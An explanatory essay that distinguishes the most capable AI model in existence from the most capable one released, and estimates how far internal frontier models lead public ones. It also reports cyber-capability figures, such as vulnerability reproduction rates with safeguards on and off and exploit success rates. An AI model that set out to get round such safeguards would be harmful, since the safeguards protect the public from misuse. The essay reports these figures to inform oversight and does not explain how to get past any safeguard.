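# Does AI risk follow the most capable model that exists or the most capable model released?

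## What a frontier model is and how it gets from training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest ability any developer has reached. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train these models, use them internally and later sell access to many of them. Release often comes months after training, so the most capable model that exists is usually not available to the public.

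Promises and rules meant to restrain AI development are often about not "advancing the frontier", which could refer to either the most capable model that exists or the most capable model released. Which reading is better depends largely on whether the danger of catastrophe comes from building ever stronger systems or from their spread to users and rivals.

### The two stages of training

A large AI model is software that learns from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions. Text or images pass through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called a weight. When the model makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights a little. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough computer chips can run the model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International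 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts.

Training starts with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text from billions or trillions of examples. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives an example of how to measure this ability. The model is shown the words "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate", the word that comes next. The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, but only 0.11 if it is 0.9. The average of this value over every word in a test text is the model's pretraining loss, so a lower loss means better prediction. A pretraining run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant.

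Post-training turns the base model into something people can work with, and its most prominent method is reinforcement learning. The developer sets the model tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Sometimes the reward reflects what human judges prefer. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer and assign the reward automatically. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company's models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things.

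People in the field disagree about how much each stage contributes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. It includes the pretraining loss of the company's models over several years. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), concludes from the same figures that OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost entirely from post-training, because the two models had nearly the same loss despite coming out almost three years apart. Pretraining began to improve again only with GPT-5.3. This history matters for judging when a developer has built a stronger model, because a company can greatly improve a model's abilities without a better base model.

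### What "more capable" means

One model is more capable than another when it does better on difficult tasks. Developers usually measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a common score. In Anthropic's own tests on the programming benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% (Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026). A more intuitive measure is how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person. According to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5 had about an even chance in August 2025 of completing software tasks that take a skilled person around two hours (AI Frontiers, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, 2025).

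Calling a model "the strongest" is a judgment over many tests, and two close rivals may each be better at some tasks. A model can excel at graduate-level science and fail at something simple, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice. Scores also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use on each problem. At a lower effort setting, Fable 5.2 matched Opus 5.5 on FrontierCode for roughly half the cost. The software around a model adds further abilities by letting it use tools and carry out long plans.

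### From checkpoint to download

A strong model can pass through six stages, and at each one more people can use it.

| Stage | What happens | Who can use the model | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | The developer saves copies of the weights while training goes on | The training team | As a rule, nothing |
| Internal testing | Staff, sometimes with invited experts, measure the model's abilities and look for dangerous behavior | The testers | Nothing at the time; often a summary at release |
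| Internal deployment | The company uses the model for real work | Employees and the company's own automated systems | Little: a remark, a research result, a risk report |
| Limited release | The company gives selected partners access | Approved organizations | That the model exists, and what the company and its partners disclose |
| Public release | The company offers the model in a product or through a paid interface | The general public | A safety document, and whatever users and independent testers find |
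| Open weights | The developer publishes the weights for download | Anyone with suitable hardware | The model itself, which they can study and alter |

Not every model goes through all six stages, and the stages overlap. For example, testing continues during internal deployment. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights private, so for them the sequence normally ends at public release.

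Outsiders can see almost nothing of the early stages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes encrypted checkpoints and an alignment evaluation, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend and could block its internal use. OpenAI published this overview on September 3, the day it launched the model.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". It adds that a model used inside the company may have different safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers get. Internal deployment lasts weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, which was available inside the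 company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. It also notes that rules in California, New York and the European Union now call for developers to report on the risks of internal use.

Even outside evaluators whom a developer invites in may be unable to publish much of what they learn. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

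Limited release became prominent in 2026 because of the newest models' cyber capabilities. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, saying it hoped to offer such capabilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. The company now sells one underlying model in two forms, which gives the public access to the frontier model but not to everything it can do. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users and has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organizations that do beneficial work in those areas can apply for Mythos.

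A release does not always have a clear date. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model it had ever "broadly deployed", but gave businesses access first so they had time to fix their security holes. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that individual subscribers would get access later.

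Unlike with other forms of release, a developer cannot withdraw a model once it has released the weights openly. A company that keeps the weights can add safeguards or switch the model off. Gangwar notes that Anthropic earlier pulled Fable and Mythos models on government orders. Such an order could not reach everyone with a copy of openly released weights.

### Why companies use a new model before they sell it

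Companies use a new model internally before releasing it partly out of caution. Testing takes time, and it is better for employees to find a model's faults than for customers to. Companies also have a strong commercial motive, which Stix and colleagues describe. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. If a model can do part of their job, the company can develop its next model faster, and that model may speed up the research further. The leading company gains the most from this, and selling the model would give its competitors the same research tool.

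Companies acted on this logic before the current generation of models. According to AI Frontiers, in 2025 Google encouraged its engineers to use an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's private data, and AI already wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI systems increasingly help build their successors, and proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI performs.

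Stix and colleagues expected that companies might go further and restrict outside access to protect their lead. The releases of 2026 do not support this so far. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and replaced it with the cheaper Fable 5.2 on November 9. Sales help pay for chips, and a company that sells nothing has to find that money elsewhere. But insiders can keep a lasting head start even when releases are frequent, because the company can already be using the next model by the time customers get the one before it.

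### The strongest models at the end of 2026

In early December 2026, the strongest models available to the public include Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. On November 10, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on its combined index, according to TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. OpenAI has been the most open about this. Its loss figures cover 13 models, and Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that one of them is an unnamed internal model. Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to that model. The figures measure only how well a base model predicts OpenAI's own code, so they do not directly show what the finished model can do.

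Better evidence of that came on December 4, when OpenAI published six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a topology problem that had been unsolved for decades. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the proof-checking program Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. Lean did not check the papers' broader results, such as the existence of infinitely many counterexamples. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026), credits the work to an internal model, so outsiders could read the proof but could not use the model that found it.

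### A model that nobody sees

Suppose a company trains the strongest model in the world and keeps it secret from customers and rivals. Has the company advanced the frontier?

When a new model advances the frontier depends on whether the frontier means the best model that exists, in which case the advance comes with training, or the best model that people can use, in which case it comes with release. Industry usage does not settle which definition is right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published with their release, says that the new model "advances the frontier in coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving", which describes a model going on sale. Three months later, Kaplan wrote about "pacing the frontier" in discussing limits based partly on pretraining loss, which a company can cross without releasing anything.

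What a company gives up by promising not to advance the frontier depends on whether a model counts once it is trained or only once it is released. If training counts, the company must hold back before the model exists, and to know where to stop, it needs some idea of how strong its rivals' unreleased models are. If only release counts, it can train the model and use it to design a stronger successor without breaking the promise, as long as it gives no outsider access. People relying on the promise can see a public release for themselves, but they would learn of a secret training run only if the company or someone inside it chose to tell them.

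## The two definitions stated exactly

Both definitions use C(m), the capability of a model m. The existing frontier, E(t), is the highest C(m) among all the models anyone has trained by time t, released or not. The released frontier, R(t), is the highest C(m) among the models the general public can use at time t.

R(t) can never be greater than E(t), because every model the public can use is also one that a developer has trained. The two are equal when the most capable model in existence is available to the public.

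The gap at time t is E(t) − R(t). The lag is the time the released frontier takes to reach the existing frontier's level at time t, which is the smallest s for which R(t + s) ≥ E(t). Someone who knew the capability of every model could calculate the gap immediately. The lag can be known for certain only once a released model reaches that level, so any earlier figure is a forecast.

### Which acts move which frontier

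The table follows a hypothetical world with a single developer for half a year. At the start, the developer's best model scores 150 on some scale and is already public.

| Month | What the developer does | E | R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nothing new | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| February | Finishes training a model that scores 155 | 155 | 150 | 5 |
| March | Uses that model for its own research | 155 | 150 | 5 |
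| April | Gives 40 partner organizations access to it | 155 | 150 | 5 |
| May | Finishes training a successor that scores 158 | 158 | 150 | 8 |
| June | Releases the 155 model to the public | 158 | 155 | 3 |

Training a model, including further post-training of an old base model, can raise only E, because the new model has not yet been released to the public. Releasing it can then raise only R, because the model already existed. A release may later bring in money or alarm a rival, but if E then rises, it is because of the training that follows. Internal deployment and limited release change neither E nor R, though they may matter for other reasons.

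The lag in February was four months, because the public got a model at the 155 level in June. The gap did not close in June, because the developer had trained a better model by then. R can also fall if a company withdraws the best public model, while E cannot fall because it includes every model anyone has trained.

### What the definitions leave open

E and R cover the whole world, but a company that talks about "the frontier" often means its own. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 advanced the company's released frontier but not the world's, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Opus 4.7 scored 157, according to *Claude Opus 4.7*, an entry in Epoch AI's model database. Anthropic's previous flagship, Opus 4.6, had scored 156, and an OpenAI model from six weeks earlier had scored 160.

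Unfinished models are harder to classify. Anthropic calls its training checkpoints "snapshots" in the Mythos Preview system card, its report on the model's abilities and safety. If every snapshot counts as a trained model, E rises throughout a training run. If only finished models count, the company decides when a model is finished, and its staff could work with a very strong snapshot for months without E officially changing. Anthropic did first give its staff an early version of Mythos Preview, after a 24-hour safety review.

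People also disagree about whether a limited release counts as a release. On April 16, 2026, Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) called Mythos Preview unreleased in its headline. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), published the same day, described the model as "released earlier". It was undisputed that only partners selected by Anthropic had access. R counts only what the general public can use, so Mythos Preview raised Anthropic's existing frontier but not its released one.

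Anthropic's usage has varied. In its May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that its capability frontier "remains set by Claude Mythos Preview", but also referred to new models "at the public frontier". Two months later, in the card for Opus 5, it compared the new model with "our most capable general-access model", Claude Fable 5. To tell whether a launch advanced the frontier, a reader has to check which model Anthropic used for comparison.

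Safeguards also make the released frontier harder to define, because they keep the public from using everything a model can do. The Opus 4.8 card includes CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known vulnerabilities in real software. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.8% of them with its safeguards off and 1.0% with them on. The released frontier in hacking therefore depends heavily on whether one measures the underlying model or the product customers get, and on how well the safeguards resist attempts to get around them.

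### How far Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.7

Anthropic introduced Opus 4.7 as its second-best model, describing it as "less broadly capable than our most powerful model". The figures in the two models' system cards are enough to quantify the difference.

Anthropic uses its own version of Epoch's index, called the Anthropic ECI. It is based on item response theory, a method from exam design. The method uses models' benchmark scores to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so it can place two models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so the results are not comparable with Epoch's public scores.

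Anthropic measures its rate of progress by fitting a straight line to its own frontier models, counting only those that beat all their predecessors. The line for the eight such models up to Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 is about 1.0 point above that line, and Mythos Preview is about 5.8 points above it.

The two distances differ by 4.8 points. The difference in scores is slightly smaller, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, nine days before Opus 4.7, and the line rises by 13.6 × 9/365, or about 0.3 points, in nine days. Mythos Preview therefore scored about 4.5 points more than Opus 4.7. At 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's public models would catch up in 4.5/13.6 of a year, or roughly four months after Opus 4.7, in the middle of August.

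The length of the wait depends somewhat on the starting date. It is four months from the launch of Opus 4.7 and nine days longer from the announcement of Mythos Preview. It is about five and a half months from the start of internal use, six weeks before the announcement, although staff were then using an early version that may have been weaker.

Later scores are consistent with the estimate. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic rated three models on the same 11 tests. Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on these tests is 4.2 points, or 3.7 months at the old rate. Opus 4.8 came out six weeks after Opus 4.7 and scored 1.4 points higher, a pace of about 12 points a year, so the public models were improving at nearly the rate used in the calculation.

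These figures are imprecise. Anthropic puts Opus 4.7 at 155.1, with a range from 152.3 to 159.0, found by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. That range is wider than the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. The score for Mythos Preview is also uncertain, because few existing benchmarks are hard enough to measure how good it is. The dates are uncertain too. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes the high score of Mythos Preview to the model's size and suspects that Anthropic evaluated it after a longer delay than usual. If so, the company reached that level earlier than the chart implies, and its head start was longer.

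The four-month figure also covers only one company, and it assumes Mythos Preview was the most capable model Anthropic had. If Anthropic had a stronger snapshot that April, the real lag was longer.

Anthropic drew a different conclusion from the scores, writing that Opus 4.7 "does not advance the capability frontier" because Mythos Preview scores higher. This is correct for Anthropic's existing frontier but wrong for its released frontier, since Opus 4.7 was the best model the company had offered to the general public.

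### Whether capability has a scale at all

Converting points into months assumes that a point stands for the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has this property. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming on a cold day as on a hot one. By contrast, if one student gets six answers right on a math test and another gets four, the first is probably better at math, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better.

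His objection to indexes like Epoch's concerns the formula that connects scores with capability:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a percentage. When α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. That distance depends on the shape of the curve, which is a convention. Lewis points out that Epoch's researchers also tried a straight line with its ends cut off, and it fitted the data equally well.

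He considers this a small problem for long trends, which look much the same whichever curve one picks. It matters more for the distance between two neighboring models, such as Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

A more serious difficulty is that the benchmarks change along with the models, because researchers write new ones to tell the current models apart. Lewis calculates that benchmarks from 2024 onward separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones. Many of the newer benchmarks test step-by-step reasoning, which newer models are especially good at. He suggests that this could explain why the index seems to speed up in 2024, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

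Other measures have versions of the same problem. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, this one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Ranking models by position avoids both problems but makes progress depend on how a company divides its improvements into releases. Lewis imagines a company holding back a far stronger model. Releasing it whole would move the top of the ranking up one place, while splitting the same improvement into 100 small upgrades would move it up 100.

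Lewis accepts that a model that scores higher than another is probably better, and that people can often tell when one difference is much larger than another. For example, the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. But people cannot determine exact sizes or rates from such comparisons.

Most of the definitions need only an ordering of the models, which is enough to find the strongest model in a set and to prove that R(t) cannot exceed E(t). The lag is the time between someone training a model and the public getting one at least as good, so stretching or squeezing the scale does not change it. The exact gap in points does depend on the scale, and so does any forecast of the lag that relies on the slope of a line, such as the four months above. The direct way to check that forecast is to see when a public model first outperformed Mythos Preview.

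Even the ranking of two models can depend on the test when they are good at different things. On nine tests of general life-science ability in the Opus 4.8 card, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview on one, tied on another and lost on seven. The size of the gap also varies by subject, which a single index hides. On the 11 common tests, Opus 4.8 covered a third of the distance from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview. But on a test of breaking into the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.7 produced a full working attack in 1.2% of attempts, Opus 4.8 in 8.8% and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. Some of that difference was deliberate, because Anthropic had experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's hacking abilities during training. A company could be close to the frontier by the index and very far from it in the skill that worries people most, so a promise about the frontier has to specify which tests count.

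### Trigger and yardstick

A restraint condition has two parts that people easily confuse. The trigger is the act the condition applies to, such as training or public release. The yardstick is the capability level the model is compared against, either that of the most capable model that exists or that of the most capable model released. "Do not advance the frontier" specifies neither part, so with two triggers and two yardsticks it could mean four different things.

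Suppose the best public model scores 150. Company A has an unreleased model that scores 155, and company B has one that scores 160, so R is 150 and E is 160.

| | Compared with the released frontier (150) | Compared with the existing frontier (160) |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | A may not train a model that scores 157 | A may train a model that scores 157, but not one that scores 161 |
| **Public release** | A may not release its 155 model, and B may not release its 160 model | A and B may release everything they have |

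"Do not train above R" is the strictest condition. It forbids every model that "do not train above E" forbids, plus those between R and E. It also leaves a developer with nothing new to release above R. If every developer obeyed, E would stop rising. R could still climb to 160 as companies released models they already had, and then it would stop too. A company that obeyed alone could match the public frontier but never pass it. Anyone can test public models, so a company could at least measure R, but it would still have to predict how strong a model will be before training ends, as with any limit on training.

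"Do not train above E" would also halt the existing frontier if everyone obeyed, while letting weaker developers catch up with the leader. But following it requires knowing how capable rivals' secret models are. Company A can see its own models and the public ones, so it knows that E is at least 155, but it does not know about B's 160 model. To be sure of keeping its promise, A would have to train nothing above 155. If it trained a 157 model, it would be assuming that someone else already had a better one, and outsiders could not check that assumption. Sharing scores would help only if companies measured the same thing, and Anthropic warns that its own index and Epoch's public one are not directly comparable.

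"Do not release above R" is the launch reading. It doesn't limit training, so if every company obeyed it, the public frontier would stay at 150 while the existing frontier kept rising and the gap grew. Companies could still launch new products that were no better than the best public model. On Epoch's figures, Anthropic could have launched Opus 4.7 under a worldwide version of this condition, because OpenAI's public model was stronger, but not under a version based only on Anthropic's own public models.

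A rule of "do not release above E" forbids nothing, because a company can release only models that exist, and E is by definition at least as high as any of them. When B releases its 160 model, that model has already raised E to 160. Limits on training avoid this problem because training creates the model, so one can compare it with the strongest model that existed just before.

Anthropic's remark about Opus 4.7 has the same form, since Anthropic was comparing a public launch with its own strongest existing model. By that test, even releasing Mythos Preview to the public would not have advanced the frontier. The comparison was fine in the system card, where Anthropic was tracking its rate of progress, but a promise not to advance the frontier in this sense would not rule out any public launch.

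The repaired condition leaves out the releasing company's own models, so a company may not release a model more capable than the best existing model from any other developer. B may then not release its 160 model, because the best that anyone else has is 155. A may release its 155 model, because B has a stronger one, even though the release raises the public frontier by five points. The repaired condition therefore restrains only the leader, for as long as it keeps its lead.

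It also brings back the need to know what rivals are hiding. A is free to release its model only because of B's secret model. If A doesn't know about that model and wants to be certain of keeping its promise, it has to compare its own model with its rivals' public models, which in practice is close to following the rule "do not release above R".

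## How far unreleased models are ahead of released ones

In early December 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 6.9 points higher than its best public model on the company's own capability index. At the recent pace, that gap equals three to four months of progress. OpenAI also has a stronger internal model, but it has published only how well that model predicts text, which is weak evidence of what the finished model can do.

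OpenAI disclosed its figures on November 22 and Anthropic on December 4. Before these disclosures, the best public evidence on the gap between unreleased and released models was the history of one model, Claude Mythos Preview.

### Mythos Preview, from first use to public release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026. The company announced the model on April 7 but gave access only to the partners selected for Project Glasswing. According to the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. The newsletter *AI 172: The First Fable* described this as the moment the public got "a Mythos-class model". The lag was therefore 15 weeks from first internal use, or nine weeks from the announcement.

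Vector Engineering Lab's *Claude Fable* describes Fable 5 as a member of the same family as Mythos Preview, but fine-tuned differently after pretraining. The two models have the same pretraining loss, which a commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) takes as confirmation that they came from one pretraining run.

Anthropic released a model of this strength about two months before mid-August, the date implied by the pace of its earlier releases. That estimate assumed gradual improvement, but Anthropic instead added safeguards to a model from the Mythos family and released it. The release date depended less on the speed of research than on when Anthropic was willing to release a model it already had.

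Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, three days after the launch, so the most capable model available to the public was again a weaker one. Fable 5 was evidently back by July, when Anthropic described it as its most capable general-access model.

Even while Fable 5 was available, outsiders had trouble measuring it. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not easily tell which of the two had answered. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the weaker model took over every time. June 9 is a fair date for when the public gained access to the model's general ability, but the safeguards kept the public from using its full strength in areas such as hacking.

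### How an ordinary launch compares

Internal use before a release usually lasts weeks or months, so 15 weeks is long but not extraordinary. Mythos Preview was unusual because, for nine weeks, selected partners had the model and the public had nothing comparable from Anthropic. The latest version had no such period. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the public and restricted forms of the model together on November 9.

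The difference in capability is often small too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, reworked a chart from METR's assessment of Anthropic that plots unnamed internal models next to public ones. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. dprkay takes each pair to be different checkpoints of one pretrained model. Anthropic's scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, so the internal versions were about three weeks ahead. The gap was larger earlier, when Mythos Preview was more than 4 points ahead of Opus 4.7 and scores were rising half as fast.

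An unreleased model can be slightly ahead on the index but far ahead in a particular skill. Anthropic's August risk report covers an unreleased system called Model 2. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, which he equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not bother to give it many general skills. If he is right, the index understates the gap in the skill that matters most for building the next model.

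Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the same test, more than Mythos 5, so in this skill the June 9 release had not caught up with the model Anthropic's staff had been using since the winter.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased November 2026 model, on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and 0.732 for the unreleased model.

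A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A loss of L means the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of e^−L (the geometric mean over the test text). This probability is 37% for GPT-3.5, 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48% for the internal model.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, considers a difference of one percentage point very important. According to overfeed.news, he writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. The internal model's loss is already nearly halfway from GPT-6.2 Astra's to 0.70.

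Anthropic's disclosure is more useful for judging the gap because it gives index scores as well as losses. It also includes three internal models, which the table lists alongside the company's main public releases since June, using the figures that 机器之心 reports.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Who can use it | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | The public | 0.250 | 169.9 |
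| Internal model | August | Anthropic | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | The public | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | The public | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | Anthropic | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | The public | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The newest internal model is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. At 29 points a year, the public models would catch up in about three months. The Fable models have improved a little more slowly, by 9.5 points in the five months from June 9 to November 9, and at that pace it would take about three and a half months. Lifland notes that the jump is about as big as the one from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Someone replying in the same thread calls the new score "on-trend", so the internal model looks like an ordinary next step.

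The lag can also be checked from the table without a trend line. Opus 5.5 overtook the August internal model in September, after roughly a month. No public Anthropic model had matched the September internal model by December 4, so that lag was already more than two months. Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's best public model at launch, but it scored 2.4 points lower than a model Anthropic had had internally since September.

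These scores have the same weaknesses as earlier ones. The uncertainty range Anthropic gave for Opus 4.7 in April was 6.7 points wide, almost as wide as the gap here. The newest internal model also has the lowest loss, which makes it more likely that it is stronger, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Anthropic tested its models in their best internal configuration, so customers may get somewhat less out of Fable 5.2 than its score implies.

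If Fable 5.2 is the best public model, the worldwide gap is at least 6.9 points, and it is larger if any other company has an internal model above 186.3. Anthropic had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model. The gap within Anthropic may also be larger than 6.9 points. Kaplan identifies the November model as the strongest one the company has deployed internally, but a stronger one may still have been in training or testing.

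### Why loss alone misjudges the gap

Anthropic's newest internal model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has 0.732, but these figures don't show which model is better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable.

A model's loss depends on the test text, since repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel. It also depends on how the company divides text into tokens. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of 25%, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. If another company splits the same word into two tokens and its model gives each a probability of 50%, the word still has a probability of 25%, but the average loss per token is 0.69, half as high.

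Comparisons within one company avoid most of these problems, but pretraining loss leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Kaplan's article pairs the two measures for several older models, and 机器之心 gives the values.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
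| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers. It has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Ranking the three models by loss alone would put GPT-4.5 first and GPT-4o about level with o3.

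The same thing happens with Anthropic's unreleased models. Its August internal model was ahead of Opus 5.5 and practically level with Fable 5.2 on loss, but its index score was lower than both, and 3.6 points below Fable 5.2's. The company can use a low loss early in a model's life to forecast what it may be able to build on that base, and Kaplan values loss for this kind of forecasting. A low loss does not establish that the company already has a more capable model.

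OpenAI's gap is therefore hard to judge from the outside. Its internal model has a loss 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's. The difference in ability may be large if OpenAI has finished post-training the internal model, but if it has barely started, that model may currently be less useful than GPT-6.2 Astra. There could also be a third model with the same loss as GPT-6.2 Astra and far better post-training, which would not stand out on the chart.

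### The steep fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's 0.029 lead in loss equals ten weeks of progress at the company's recent rate or sixteen months at its earlier rate. Cotra and Denain, working at METR with Tom Cunningham, estimated these rates by fitting two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the average rate from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, about 0.04 a year, the lead would be more than eight months.

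METR is cautious about the sevenfold speed-up in loss. According to 机器之心, METR estimates that the speed-up is between four and ten times, and it found no acceleration of similar size in the capability index. The two measures do not move together at a stable rate, so a sevenfold speed-up in loss does not mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast.

The shape of the curve may also be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for that. But a failure to correct for it would distort the early part of the curve, long before the steep fall.

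In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) raises a different objection, accepting the data but disputing what it means for the future. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had not been able to use well. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud in similar terms, and Spud dates from around March 2026, at the bend in METR's plot. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation but favors it until someone offers a better one.

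If gw is right, part of the steep fall in loss is a one-time catch-up, and loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The company's 0.029 would then correspond to more than ten weeks of progress. It would also mean that a developer can have years of unused progress while its published loss barely changes.

### What outsiders cannot see

Public leaderboards and trend lines track the most capable released models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains the standard method, which both Epoch and METR have used. Each point on the trend line is a model that beat all earlier releases, plotted at its release date. Unreleased models do not appear, and if a company's staff start using a model in February but the company releases it in June, the model is dated to June.

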